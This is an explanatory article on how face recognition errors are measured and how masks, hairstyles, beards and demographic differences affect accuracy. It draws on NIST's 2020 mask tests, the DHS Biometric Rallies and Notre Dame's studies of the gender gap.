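# How occlusion, demographic differences and adversarial perturbation affect face recognition

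## How face recognition decides, and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, or searches a database of named faces for the person in a photograph. People use it to unlock phones and board flights, and police forces and shops use it to look for particular people in camera images. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces the first fully automatic system to Takeo Kanade in 1973. For decades afterwards, engineers mostly chose by hand what a system should measure, such as the distances between points on the face. Since the 2010s, neural networks have learned what to measure from large collections of labelled photographs, and error rates have fallen greatly.

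The remaining errors in face recognition are more common when a mask, glasses or hair covers part of the face (occlusion), and they affect some groups of people more than others. Someone can also cause errors deliberately by altering the image (adversarial perturbation). All three factors affect the result through the same chain of computation.

### From photograph to score

The software first finds the face in the picture, which is called detection. It then crops the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place each time, which is called alignment. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose training method many later systems share, locates five points on the face and uses them to cut out a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels.

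A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers called the embedding, which has 512 entries in ArcFace. As Kim and colleagues point out, the network mixes all visible cues together, including scars, expression and age. No single entry therefore stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes, and the software cannot ignore a beard or a mask by leaving out particular entries. When a person enrols, the system stores the embedding, often with the photograph, as the reference. When a new image, the probe, arrives, the system computes its embedding and compares it with the reference.

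The usual comparison treats each embedding as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For embeddings a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

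Photographs of the same person score high against each other because of how the network is trained. During training, it must assign each photograph to the right person among thousands, each of whom has a direction in the space. ArcFace adds a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph and its own person's direction before it evaluates the assignment. To assign photographs correctly despite this margin, the network must place all photographs of one person much closer to their common direction than to anyone else's.

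Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on photographs of people the network had not trained on. The margin reduced the average angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of that person's embeddings from 33.97 to 28.05 degrees. The average angle between one person's centre and the nearest other person's hardly changed, from 65.60 to 66.55 degrees, so the gain on that test came almost entirely from tighter clusters.

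In the last step, the system compares the similarity score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it. A threshold set for one product cannot be reused for another, because developers choose their own scales. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US standards institute that tests commercial algorithms, gives examples of scales running from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. A score is also not a probability, so a cosine of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that both images show the same person.

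### Two tasks and their errors

Verification, or 1:1 comparison, means checking whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when its owner looks at it. Testers measure its accuracy with genuine pairs (two images of one person) and impostor pairs (images of two different people). The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below it.

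Suppose a tester has ten pairs of each kind, with these invented scores:

- Genuine: 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.46, 0.38, 0.29
- Impostor: 0.44, 0.35, 0.31, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.07, 0.02, −0.04

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Correct answers, all 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 50% | 75% |

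Raising the threshold keeps more strangers out but also locks out more owners. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can reduce both errors at once. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and operators usually choose one that meets a target false positive rate. NIST does the same to compare algorithms. In one table, it sets every algorithm to an overall FMR of 0.00001 (one in 100,000) and then compares their FNMRs.

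A deployed system normally applies one threshold to everyone because, as NIST notes, it usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, the same threshold gives the groups different error rates. This difference is called a demographic differential, and NIST summarizes such differences with measures of inequality.

Identification, or 1:N search, compares one probe with a gallery of N enrolled images. Testers run two sets of searches. In searches for people who are not in the gallery, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share that return anyone at or above the threshold. In searches for people who are in the gallery, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share that return the right person. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is 100% minus the TPIR.

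Some police searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for an investigator to review. A search for someone who is not in the gallery therefore always returns the wrong people, so FPIR is 100%, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the investigator.

### What a large gallery does to a small error

Search is harder than verification because there are N chances to go wrong. The derivation, which appears in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, is short. Take a person who is not in the gallery. Each comparison correctly comes out below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N. A false alarm is any other outcome:

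FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons (its FMR), the probability that a search of a gallery of 180,000 produces no false match is (0.999999)^180,000, or about 0.835. The FPIR is therefore about 16.5%, so about one search in six for an absent person would produce a false alarm.

When N × FMR is small, FPIR is approximately N × FMR, so a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false alarms. This approximation gives 18% in the example above, which is somewhat too high. At a million entries, it gives 100%, while the full formula gives 63%. NIST gives the example of a casino with the same FMR and a list of 500 known cheats. The FPIR is then 1 in 2,000, but with 10,000 visitors a day, staff still have to deal with five false alarms daily.

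Operators can reduce false positives by raising the threshold. To hold FPIR at 0.1% with 180,000 entries, the FMR has to fall to about one in 180 million, and the stricter threshold rejects some true matches. A miss rate is therefore incomplete without the FPIR at the same threshold. Kim and colleagues cite a remarkably low FNIR of 0.13% against a gallery of 12.4 million in NIST's tests, but a reader also needs the FPIR to know how often the system would return a false match when the person is not in the gallery.

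The formula does not hold for every product. Most search algorithms run N separate comparisons and sort the results, but NIST found that a significant minority do not. Some developers rescale the scores after looking at the whole gallery. Others build an index or a graph beforehand and compare the probe with only part of it. With certain algorithms, FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, and it can be measured only by running searches and counting the false alarms.

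There is a further simplification in the formula, a single FMR for all pairs of people. NIST's fuller version gives every combination of groups its own rate. For a probe from group i, and a gallery with n_j entries from each group j:

FPIR_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j)

A hypothetical example in NIST's slides has a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and women never match men. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then raises a false alarm 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who is not in it. The rate is more than twenty times higher for women even though the gallery holds fewer of them.

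### Where each kind of stress acts

Occlusion mostly lowers genuine scores. A mask or hat appears in one photograph but not the other, so the two embeddings of the same person are less similar. If masks lowered every genuine score in the invented data above by 0.10, with the threshold at 0.40, FNMR would rise from 20% to 30% and FMR would not change.

A covering can make two photos of the same person look different to the software, but one that two strangers share can make them look alike. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, used both effects to build a deliberately hard test from police mugshots. Their genuine pairs show the same man clean-shaven in one photo and fully bearded in the other, and their impostor pairs show two different men with full beards.

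Resemblance within a group raises impostor scores. Adding 0.10 to every impostor score in the same data raises FMR from 10% to 30% and leaves FNMR unchanged. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise primarily because faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even in pristine images. A better camera would therefore not remove them. NIST says the software may also contribute, because a network trained on photographs of too few people from a group may be poor at telling members of that group apart.

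Demographic differences can also affect genuine scores through the way photographs are taken. When poor lighting underexposes dark skin, or a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle, the system can fail to match people with their own reference photographs. A report that one group suffers "more errors" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the type of error, because a false non-match at a border gate causes a delay, while a false match on a watchlist may lead to a wrongful stop.

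An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker computes to move one chosen score across the threshold, either a genuine score to below it (dodging) or an impostor score to above it (impersonation). In the invented data, an attacker could move the impostor pair at 0.02 past 0.40 while the other nineteen scores stay the same. A test with millions of ordinary pairs would not detect this. FMR measures how often strangers match by accident, so an algorithm with a very low FMR may still be easy to fool deliberately.

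### Labeled Faces in the Wild and the single accuracy figure

Academic papers often report the percentage of correct answers on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced this set in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007) to move research away from studio portraits. It holds 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from news articles on the web. The standard test has 6,000 pairs in ten groups, each with 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs. Researchers choose the best threshold on nine groups, apply it to the tenth, repeat until each group has been tested, and average the accuracy.

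For some years, accuracy on LFW was informative. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported 98.52%, the first result above the human figure of 97.53%, and ArcFace reached 99.83% in 2018. In September 2026, *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) reported an addition to its method that raised accuracy from 99.82% to 99.83% on LFW and from 96.13% to 97.16% on AgeDB, a test whose pairs are decades apart in age. A real improvement therefore barely shows on LFW. A score of 99.83% means about ten wrong answers, and the set's home page counts six genuine pairs with wrong labels (though it lists seven), so a flawless system would score about 99.9%. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, uses LFW as the easiest of its three tests.

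Accuracy also adds the two kinds of error together, so in the table above the thresholds 0.40 and 0.50 both give 85% with quite different mixtures of false matches and false non-matches. The set is too small to be a good test of search. A system with no false matches in LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs could still have a true FMR of around one in 1,000, and at that rate practically every search of a 180,000-person gallery would raise a false alarm. *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* (2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported that one system scored 99.77% on the LFW pairs but 92.09% when it had to find the right person in a gallery with false alarms held to 0.1%.

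The impostor pairs are mostly easy as well, because the makers drew them at random, and two random people often differ in sex, age or ethnicity. NIST pairs strangers who share all three. According to its home page, Labeled Faces in the Wild has few women, very few people over 80, and little or no representation of many ethnicities, and strong occlusion is not a major part of it. The page also warns against treating the set as a thorough vetting of commercial software. The standard photographs contain no adversarial changes, so the score does not measure resistance to deliberate attack.

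Wu and colleagues tested 15 models on LFW and on three new sets that cover cases LFW leaves out, each with the same format of 6,000 pairs. Average accuracy was 99.79% on LFW, 92.62% on the beard pairs, 82.81% on pairs with very bright or very dark faces, and 71.56% on twins, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs drawn at random from the same mugshot collection gave about 99.8%, so the mugshots themselves were not the difficulty.

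The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, so an ordinary user should not expect these error rates. The selection also makes the groups hard to compare. On the bright-and-dark set, one ArcFace model scored 81.73% overall, with 95.00% for Black men and 65.33% for white women. But the researchers kept the hardest 1,000 genuine pairs in each group, from about 7,000 candidates for white women and 1,808 for Black men. Taking the same number from a larger pool yields harder pairs, so some of the 30-point gap may come from how they built the test.

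## Face masks: the NIST tests and what followed

Before 2020, developers built most face recognition software for uncovered faces. When travellers began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST knew of no large independent test of how well the software worked on masked faces. It ran two that year. Their error rates describe software from 2019 and 2020 and are now out of date, but the design of the tests lets readers separate the effect of the mask from the effect of everything else in the photograph.

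### The July 2020 test

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reports tests of 89 verification algorithms on masked faces. Companies and a few universities had sent the algorithms to NIST between April 2019 and March 2020, not expecting them to be tested this way. The images showed about 1 million people. The reference photos were 1,019,232 portraits of applicants for US immigration benefits, which officials had taken with good lighting and a white background. The probes were 5,225,633 webcam pictures of travellers entering the country. Border staff take these in a hurry, so heads are often tilted and faces are sometimes too dark.

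NIST added the masks to the photos digitally. A program called Dlib located points on each traveller's face, and NIST's software drew a solid shape over the lower part. The masks were light blue or black, and either wide enough to cover the cheeks or round like an N95 respirator. Their top edge sat below the nose ("low"), at a typical height on the nose ("medium") or near the eyes ("high"). Each picture existed with and without the mask, so pose and lighting stayed the same and any change in the score came from the mask.

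For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 on unmasked faces and used the same threshold for masked faces. The most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the mask that reached highest on the face, which hid around 70% of it. Some algorithms that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs without masks rejected between 20% and 50% with them. The table gives the false non-match rates (FNMR) of four algorithms with wide, light-blue masks.

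| Developer | No mask | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| VisionLabs | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Innovatrics | 0.6% | 5.4% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

Accuracy on unmasked faces did not reliably predict accuracy on masked ones. VisionLabs made slightly fewer errors than Deepglint without masks but more than twice as many with the medium mask. The headline figure of 5% applies only to the most accurate algorithms. In the full results, the middle-ranked algorithm rejected 1.2% of genuine pairs without masks and 39.9% with the medium mask. Of the 89 algorithms, 36 rejected more than half of the masked travellers, although eight of those also failed on most of the unmasked ones.

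Ngan and colleagues found that the median algorithm's false non-match rate rose by factors of about 10, 25 and 36 for low, medium and high masks. The last factor is based on a smaller sample, because NIST tested only 21 algorithms with the high version of the wide, light-blue mask. Among the 20 tested with both the low and high versions, the high mask typically produced 5.7 times as many false non-matches as the low one. NIST included the low position because an airport could ask travellers to briefly pull their masks below the nose. This would have brought Deepglint's error rate almost back to normal, but Idemia's algorithm would still have rejected one traveller in five.

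Wide masks caused roughly twice as many false non-matches as round ones, which leave more of the cheeks visible. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and NIST does not know why. For example, the false non-match rate of Neurotechnology's algorithm rose from 34.5% to 48.9% when the medium mask changed from light blue to black. Vocord's algorithm was an exception, with a rate that fell slightly from 5.0% to 4.6%.

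These totals combine two kinds of failure. An algorithm may fail to find a face and so produce no embedding, or it may produce an embedding that scores too low against the reference. With the medium light-blue mask, an algorithm from the developer 3DiVi produced no embedding for about 60% of the images in a sample of 10,000. This accounts for most of its 67.6% FNMR, so 3DiVi mainly needed a better face detector. Idemia's algorithm failed this way on only 0.7% of the sample. Nearly all of its rejections came from low scores, so it mainly needed a better recogniser. Even for Deepglint, missing embeddings seem to account for about half of the remaining errors.

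Masks on the probe had a much smaller effect on comparisons between different people. For most algorithms the FMR fell, usually by less than a factor of two. This is partly because NIST's scoring rules give a low score to a comparison without an embedding, so it cannot become a false match. Masks therefore did not help impostors get through, but they added work for border staff. A traveller whom the system rejects can normally try again with a straighter head or in better light, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm systematically fails on masks.

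### The November 2020 test

By November, developers had submitted 65 more algorithms, this time knowing that NIST would test them on masked faces. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) covers these and the older algorithms, 152 in all, and adds tests with red and white masks.

Some developers made large gains within months. With the medium light-blue mask, Idemia's FNMR fell from 64.7% to 5.4%, and Fujitsu's from 50.5% to 4.3%. Both companies also improved on bare faces, so some of the gain may not have come from work on masks. Other developers made no progress. The two algorithms from Awidit Systems had FNMRs of 86.4% and 86.7%. The median FNMR of the newer algorithms was only about 25% below that of the older ones, and the most accurate algorithm with this mask was still the one Deepglint had submitted in November 2019.

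The best algorithms now rejected between 2.4% and 5% of masked travellers, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of unmasked ones. According to Ngan and colleagues, the masked rates matched the best performance on bare faces in mid-2017. In their slides from the month before, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) had said that masks set the technology back two to three years.

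Mask shape and height mattered a little less than before. Low, medium and high masks multiplied the median newer algorithm's FNMR by about 6, 20 and 30, and wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as round ones. Colour could matter a great deal. A newer algorithm from CyberLink rejected 13% of travellers in white masks and 43% in red ones of the same shape, while one from Dahua rejected between 5.8% and 6.6% across all four colours. An operator could not have predicted either result from the overall ranking. Black and red masks tended to cause the most errors.

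### Why two masks are different from one

The November test also put masks on both photos. This represents cases such as an airline comparing a masked photo of a passenger taken at check-in with another masked photo taken at the gate. Many algorithms rejected fewer genuine pairs than when only the probe had a mask, but for most of them the FMR rose to between 10 and 100 times its usual level at the same threshold. An algorithm set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

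The likely reason is that the mask itself becomes part of the embedding. A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose that a bare photo's embedding has length 1, and that a mask adds the same extra component of length k to every embedding, at right angles to everything that distinguishes people. If two bare photos have a cosine similarity of s, then:

- with one mask, the similarity is s / √(1 + k²)
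- with two masks, it is (s + k²) / (1 + k²)

In the first case the mask makes one arrow longer and turns it away from the other, so every positive score falls. In the second, both arrows turn in the same direction. With k = 0.5, the scores come out as follows:

| Pair | No masks | One mask | Two masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Two strangers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

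This reproduces NIST's pattern. A mask on one face lowers both genuine and impostor scores, so FNMR rises and FMR falls slightly. Masks on both faces raise both scores, so FNMR falls back and FMR rises. With a threshold of 0.65, two strangers who scored 0.57 without masks would score 0.66 with them and match. The model leaves out that masks also hide the nose and mouth, which would have helped to tell the strangers apart. It also assumes identical masks. NIST's results for two masks come from medium, wide, light-blue ones, so people who wear different masks in real life might resemble one another less.

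An operator could raise the threshold for pairs of masked photos, but this would cancel some or all of the improvement in FNMR. NIST's press release for the November test, *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, points out that a stranger is far more likely to unlock a phone if its stored photo shows the owner in a mask.

NIST had not yet tested masks in one-to-many searches, but the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how the extra false matches would add up. If the gallery contains 300 masked passengers and the FMR is 1 in 100,000, a search for someone who is not among them raises a false alarm 0.3% of the time. If the FMR rises by a factor of 10 to 100, the false alarm rate rises to between 3% and 26%.

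Two of the newer algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, avoided the problem. Their FMR stayed roughly constant whether neither, one or both of the photos showed a mask. Ngan and colleagues sketch how a developer might achieve this. The software first checks each photo for a mask. It computes two sets of features from an unmasked face, one for the whole face and one for the area around the eyes, but only the eye features from a masked face. It then compares whole faces when both photos are unmasked and eye regions in every other case, so the mask hardly affects the comparison.

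### Drawn masks and real ones

Ngan and colleagues list what their simulation leaves out, including several ways real masks vary. They used Dlib to fit each mask to the traveller's face, whereas manufactured masks come in a few sizes, and no simulation could cover all the ways people wear them. Every simulated mask was a single colour, but a pattern might make it harder for the software to locate the face. Someone also suggested to NIST that a person who always wears the same printed mask would be easier to recognise, but NIST did not want to encourage developers to rely on this.

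NIST's tests also could not show how a real mask affects the camera, because software drew the masks after the border camera had taken the picture. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the scene, so a black mask may cause the camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, and a white mask may leave it too dark. A camera that detects a face before it focuses may fail to find a masked one.

The list also includes points unrelated to the mask's appearance. NIST did not add glasses or goggles, which would cover more of the face. The travellers were cooperating and mostly looked at the camera, unlike people filmed by surveillance cameras in the street. NIST did not train or adjust any algorithm on the test images. It left out the staff who check a face after the system rejects it, and it did not break the results down by demographic group. The July list had two more items, newer algorithms and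 masks on both photos, which the November test covered.

The 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, held by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in Maryland that autumn, tested commercial systems on people wearing real masks. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes how 582 volunteers with roots in 60 countries walked up one at a time in a rough simulation of an airport. The systems had to take a usable photo and then identify the person. Masks reduced the median system's success rate from 93% to 77%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*, a report on a talk by the test facility's technical director, Yevgeniy Sirotin. The best system identified 96% of masked volunteers.

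The best systems had similar failure rates in the two tests. The best Rally system failed on 4% of masked people, and the best NIST algorithms on 2.4% to 5%. The median Rally system failed on 23%, compared with 40% for the middle-ranked algorithm in NIST's July test. This gap does not show that drawn masks are harder than real ones, because the tests differed in other ways. A panel of experts selects the systems for the Rallies, while NIST's field included algorithms that hardly worked on bare faces. The Rally developers had also had half a year to prepare for masks. In addition, the Rally measures identification and includes camera failures, while NIST measures verification at a very strict FMR.

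A direct comparison would require running the same algorithms on photos of the same people in real and drawn masks. DHS collected suitable photos during the Rally. Its science directorate, DHS S&T (2020), used two devices to photograph all 582 volunteers without a mask, in a black surgical mask, in a blue surgical mask, in a white round mask, and in their own mask, producing 5,820 frontal images. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers* notes that NIST researchers were interested in checking their results against the department's images of real masks.

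The systems had improved by the next Rally, in 2021, when DHS tested 50 combinations of camera system and algorithm on 601 people. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) gives an average success rate of 95% without masks and 86% with them. Three quarters of all errors happened while the system was taking the photo, and the rest during matching. NIST's tests start from a finished photograph, so they could not have measured most of these failures.

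### How developers adapted

NIST runs each algorithm as a sealed package and does not know which ones were designed for masks, so its tests do not show how Idemia or Fujitsu improved so quickly. Academic papers do describe methods. In the simplest, developers draw masks on the training photographs, as NIST did on its test photographs. Each masked copy keeps the label of the person shown, so the network learns to place it near that person's unmasked photos and to rely less on the mouth and the lower part of the nose. Hsu and colleagues altered existing photo collections in this way in 2022. *PLGSA-Transformer* (Abdullah, 2026) summarises their work and reports that the change made their network more accurate across differences in pose, lighting and age.

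Developers can also train directly on pairs of images that show one person with and without a mask. Training reduces a contrastive loss, a penalty that is lower when the two embeddings of one person are close together and those of different people are far apart. This addresses the usual situation at a border, where a masked traveller is compared with an unmasked passport photo. Real pairs are scarce, which is one reason drawn masks are so common in training.

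Another approach gives more weight to the area around the eyes. Hariri, whose work Abdullah also summarises, cut away the covered part of the face and computed features only from the rest. Later networks keep the whole image but use attention, which learns how much weight to give each part. Abdullah adds a map that marks the eyes, brows and forehead, so the network does not have to learn from examples alone which part of a masked face is visible.

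Some methods instead try to restore the hidden part of the face. *Inclusive Review on Advances in Masked Human Face Recognition Technologies* (Abdul Amir and Nemer, 2025) describes systems in which a generative network fills in the nose and mouth before the comparison. The result may look convincing, but the network infers these features from the visible part of the face and from other people's faces, so it adds no new evidence about the person's identity.

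In results from July 2026, Abdullah's system was 97.2% accurate in deciding whether a masked and an unmasked photo showed the same person. Its predecessor reached 95.0%, but on a different set of photographs. The test of Abdullah's system is weak evidence of how it would perform at a border, because it used only part of a collection of 858 paired images, too few to measure an FMR anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

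Abdullah's paper is more informative about thresholds. The system estimates how much of each face is covered and adjusts the threshold accordingly:

threshold = base threshold × (1 + β × occlusion score)

Here β sets the strength of the adjustment. The occlusion scores all lay between 0.43 and 0.52, and the threshold changed by only 3% to 4%. Abdullah attributes this to the data, in which the same person rarely appears with several kinds of covering. The system's scores also separated genuine from impostor pairs almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (a measure of that separation) of 1.0000. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from the placement of the threshold, which the adjustment was meant to improve.

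NIST continued its mask test after 2020 and renamed it, along with its other face recognition tests, in July 2023. Neurotechnology's vendor page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, written after the renaming, counts 263 submissions and ranks the company's own algorithm third for matching masked probes against unmasked reference photos. In July 2020, the company's algorithm had rejected more than a third of travellers in medium masks. The ranking shows that the order has changed since then, but not how often the software still fails. NIST updated its general verification test in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports rankings from that update for mugshots, visa photos and border photos, but none for masks.

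### Masks and demographic groups

In both 2020 reports, NIST postponed a breakdown by demographic group until developers had submitted algorithms that could handle masks better. The main evidence therefore comes from the Rallies. In 2020, a third of the 60 systems identified at least 95% of unmasked volunteers in every racial group. With masks, no system reached 95% for volunteers who identified as Black or African American, according to Biometric Update's report on Sirotin's talk. The best system identified 96% of all masked volunteers, so it must have identified more than 96% of those in the other groups combined. The size of the gap is unknown because the report doesn't give masked success rates for individual groups.

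In the 2021 Rally, systems identified 93% of people with darker skin and 97% of those with lighter skin, and error rates were 3% higher for women than for men. Biometric Update does not separate masked from unmasked volunteers in these figures, so they don't show whether masks widened either gap. The best systems made no errors matching women or people with dark skin.

In 2020, Sirotin attributed the problem partly to the matching and partly to the camera. The strong contrast between a bright white mask and dark skin makes it harder to take a usable picture of the face. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that even without masks, systems in DHS tests failed more often to capture volunteers with darker skin. Skin tone also affected the matching scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and algorithm, and the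 researchers suspect that poor images were part of the cause.

If exposure causes much of the gap, NIST's tests with drawn masks would not show that effect, even with results broken down by group. The border cameras had set their exposure for bare faces, and adding a white shape afterwards in software does not darken the skin above it.

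## Hairstyles and beards: the Notre Dame experiments on the gap between women and men

Most face recognition software makes more errors on women than on men. NIST's 2019 report found more false matches for women across many algorithms and, with some exceptions, more false non-matches. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) points out that NIST listed "analyze cause and effect" among the things it had not done. Since 2020, Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame has argued that hair explains much of the gap, because it covers part of many faces and women and men usually wear it differently.

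Accuracy still differed between women and men when the Notre Dame group trained networks on equal numbers of each. Many people suspect that the gap comes from training data, because the photo collections developers use show more men. About 73% of the people in ArcFace's training set are male. The group also looked for a cause in the test photographs. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya K.S. and colleagues (2020) kept only photographs with neutral expressions, then only those with level heads, then only those with foreheads free of hair and hats, and the gap remained each time.

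### Equal amounts of visible face

Albiero and Bowyer then considered hair over the whole face. Most of their photos came from MORPH, a collection of police mugshots with even lighting and a plain grey background. They used about 46,000 MORPH photos of white people and 81,000 of Black people, plus a smaller Notre Dame set with photos of 430 white people, nearly all young.

The group compares scores with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which expresses the distance between two averages in units of spread:

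d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of two sets of scores, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The larger d′ is between genuine and impostor scores, the more easily the software can separate them. In the mugshots of Black people, this d′ was 9.97 for men and 8.32 for women. The researchers also calculate d′ between women's and men's scores of the same kind (genuine or impostor), where zero means the averages are equal.

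Albiero and Bowyer used BiSeNet to measure how much of each photograph the face filled. This network labels every pixel as skin, nose, hair, clothing and so on, and they counted skin, brows, eyes, ears, nose and mouth as face. In the mugshots, women's faces more often filled 25% to 45% of the crop, while men's more often filled 45% to 70%. Women's hair tended to cover the ears and the sides of the face, and men's chins reached slightly lower.

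They then equalised the visible area. First, they found the pixels that showed face in fewer than 10% of women's photos and blanked them out in everyone's photos. Second, they matched each woman's photo with the man's photo whose visible face had the most similar outline. They measured similarity by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that show face in both photos divided by the number that show face in at least one. If a woman's photo has 5,000 face pixels, a man's has 5,500 and they share 4,800, the result is 4,800 / 5,700, or 0.84. In MORPH, the matching left 4,730 photos of each sex for white people and 12,383 of each sex for Black people.

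On these photos, with the same recogniser and no retraining, women's genuine scores were as good as men's or slightly better, but women's impostor scores were still higher. Equalising the visible face had removed the cause of women's extra false non-matches but not of their extra false matches.

In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with two more recognisers, one of them a leading commercial product, and with web photographs of Asian celebrities. The mugshot result held. Among the celebrities, the difference in false non-match rate (FNMR) shrank, but women still had the higher rate. Makeup explained a little more. When the researchers also balanced the number of photos with makeup, white women's FNMR in the mugshots fell further, and the gap among the celebrities narrowed again but did not close.

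### Why two women score as more alike than two men

Albiero and Bowyer suggested a biological reason for the impostor gap, namely that women's faces vary less than men's. They tested this with eigenfaces, an older technique that rebuilds each photograph as a weighted mixture of template images. More varied faces require more templates. To capture 95% of the variation within each group in MORPH, they needed 187 templates for white women and 222 for white men, and 229 for Black women and 287 for Black men.

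The evidence was mixed, however. In the Notre Dame set, women needed slightly more templates than men, 82 against 80. A MORPH sample matched to it in size and age gave a similar result, so sample size and age may explain this. The researchers also selected men whose faces were easy to rebuild, to see whether a less varied group of men would score like the women. Among white people, the men's and women's impostor scores did move closer together, but the researchers could not reproduce the experiment for Black people. Men had better impostor scores even where the two sexes needed nearly the same number of templates.

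The group's 2021 paper added a test that clustered people by the similarity of their embeddings. Women mostly merged into clusters sooner than men, but the impostor scores come from the same embeddings, so this is largely the same gap measured another way. The paper also cites face measurements, such as an average height of 172.5 mm for young white women and 187.5 mm for young white men. Averages do not show that women differ less from one another, and alignment removes much of the size difference before faces are compared.

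Another, simpler possible explanation for the gap is that men's hairstyles and facial hair vary more. A bearded and a clean-shaven stranger look less alike than two clean-shaven ones, so this variation gives men some protection against false matches. The first two studies had left beards in place because BiSeNet's hair label covers only hair that grows from the scalp. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) found facial hair in 70% of the mugshots of white men and 90% of those of Black men, although its software sometimes misclassified shadows as stubble. Some men but almost no women were bald.

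Bhatta and colleagues removed the photos with beards or bald heads. They then matched the remaining women and men by hair shape, requiring an intersection over union of at least 0.8. They tested ArcFace and a second recogniser trained on equal numbers of women and men. The table gives d′ between women's and men's scores.

| Recogniser and photos | Impostor, before | Impostor, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
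|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MORPH, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, MORPH, Black | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| ArcFace, Notre Dame, white | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Balanced training, MORPH, white | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Balanced training, MORPH, Black | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Balanced training, Notre Dame, white | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

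This time the impostor gap also shrank, by 24% to 89%. In their preprint, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) wrote that hair could explain "nearly all" of the difference in accuracy. In the published version, they call hair a major causal factor. That description fits the table better, since three quarters of the impostor gap remained for white people in MORPH with ArcFace.

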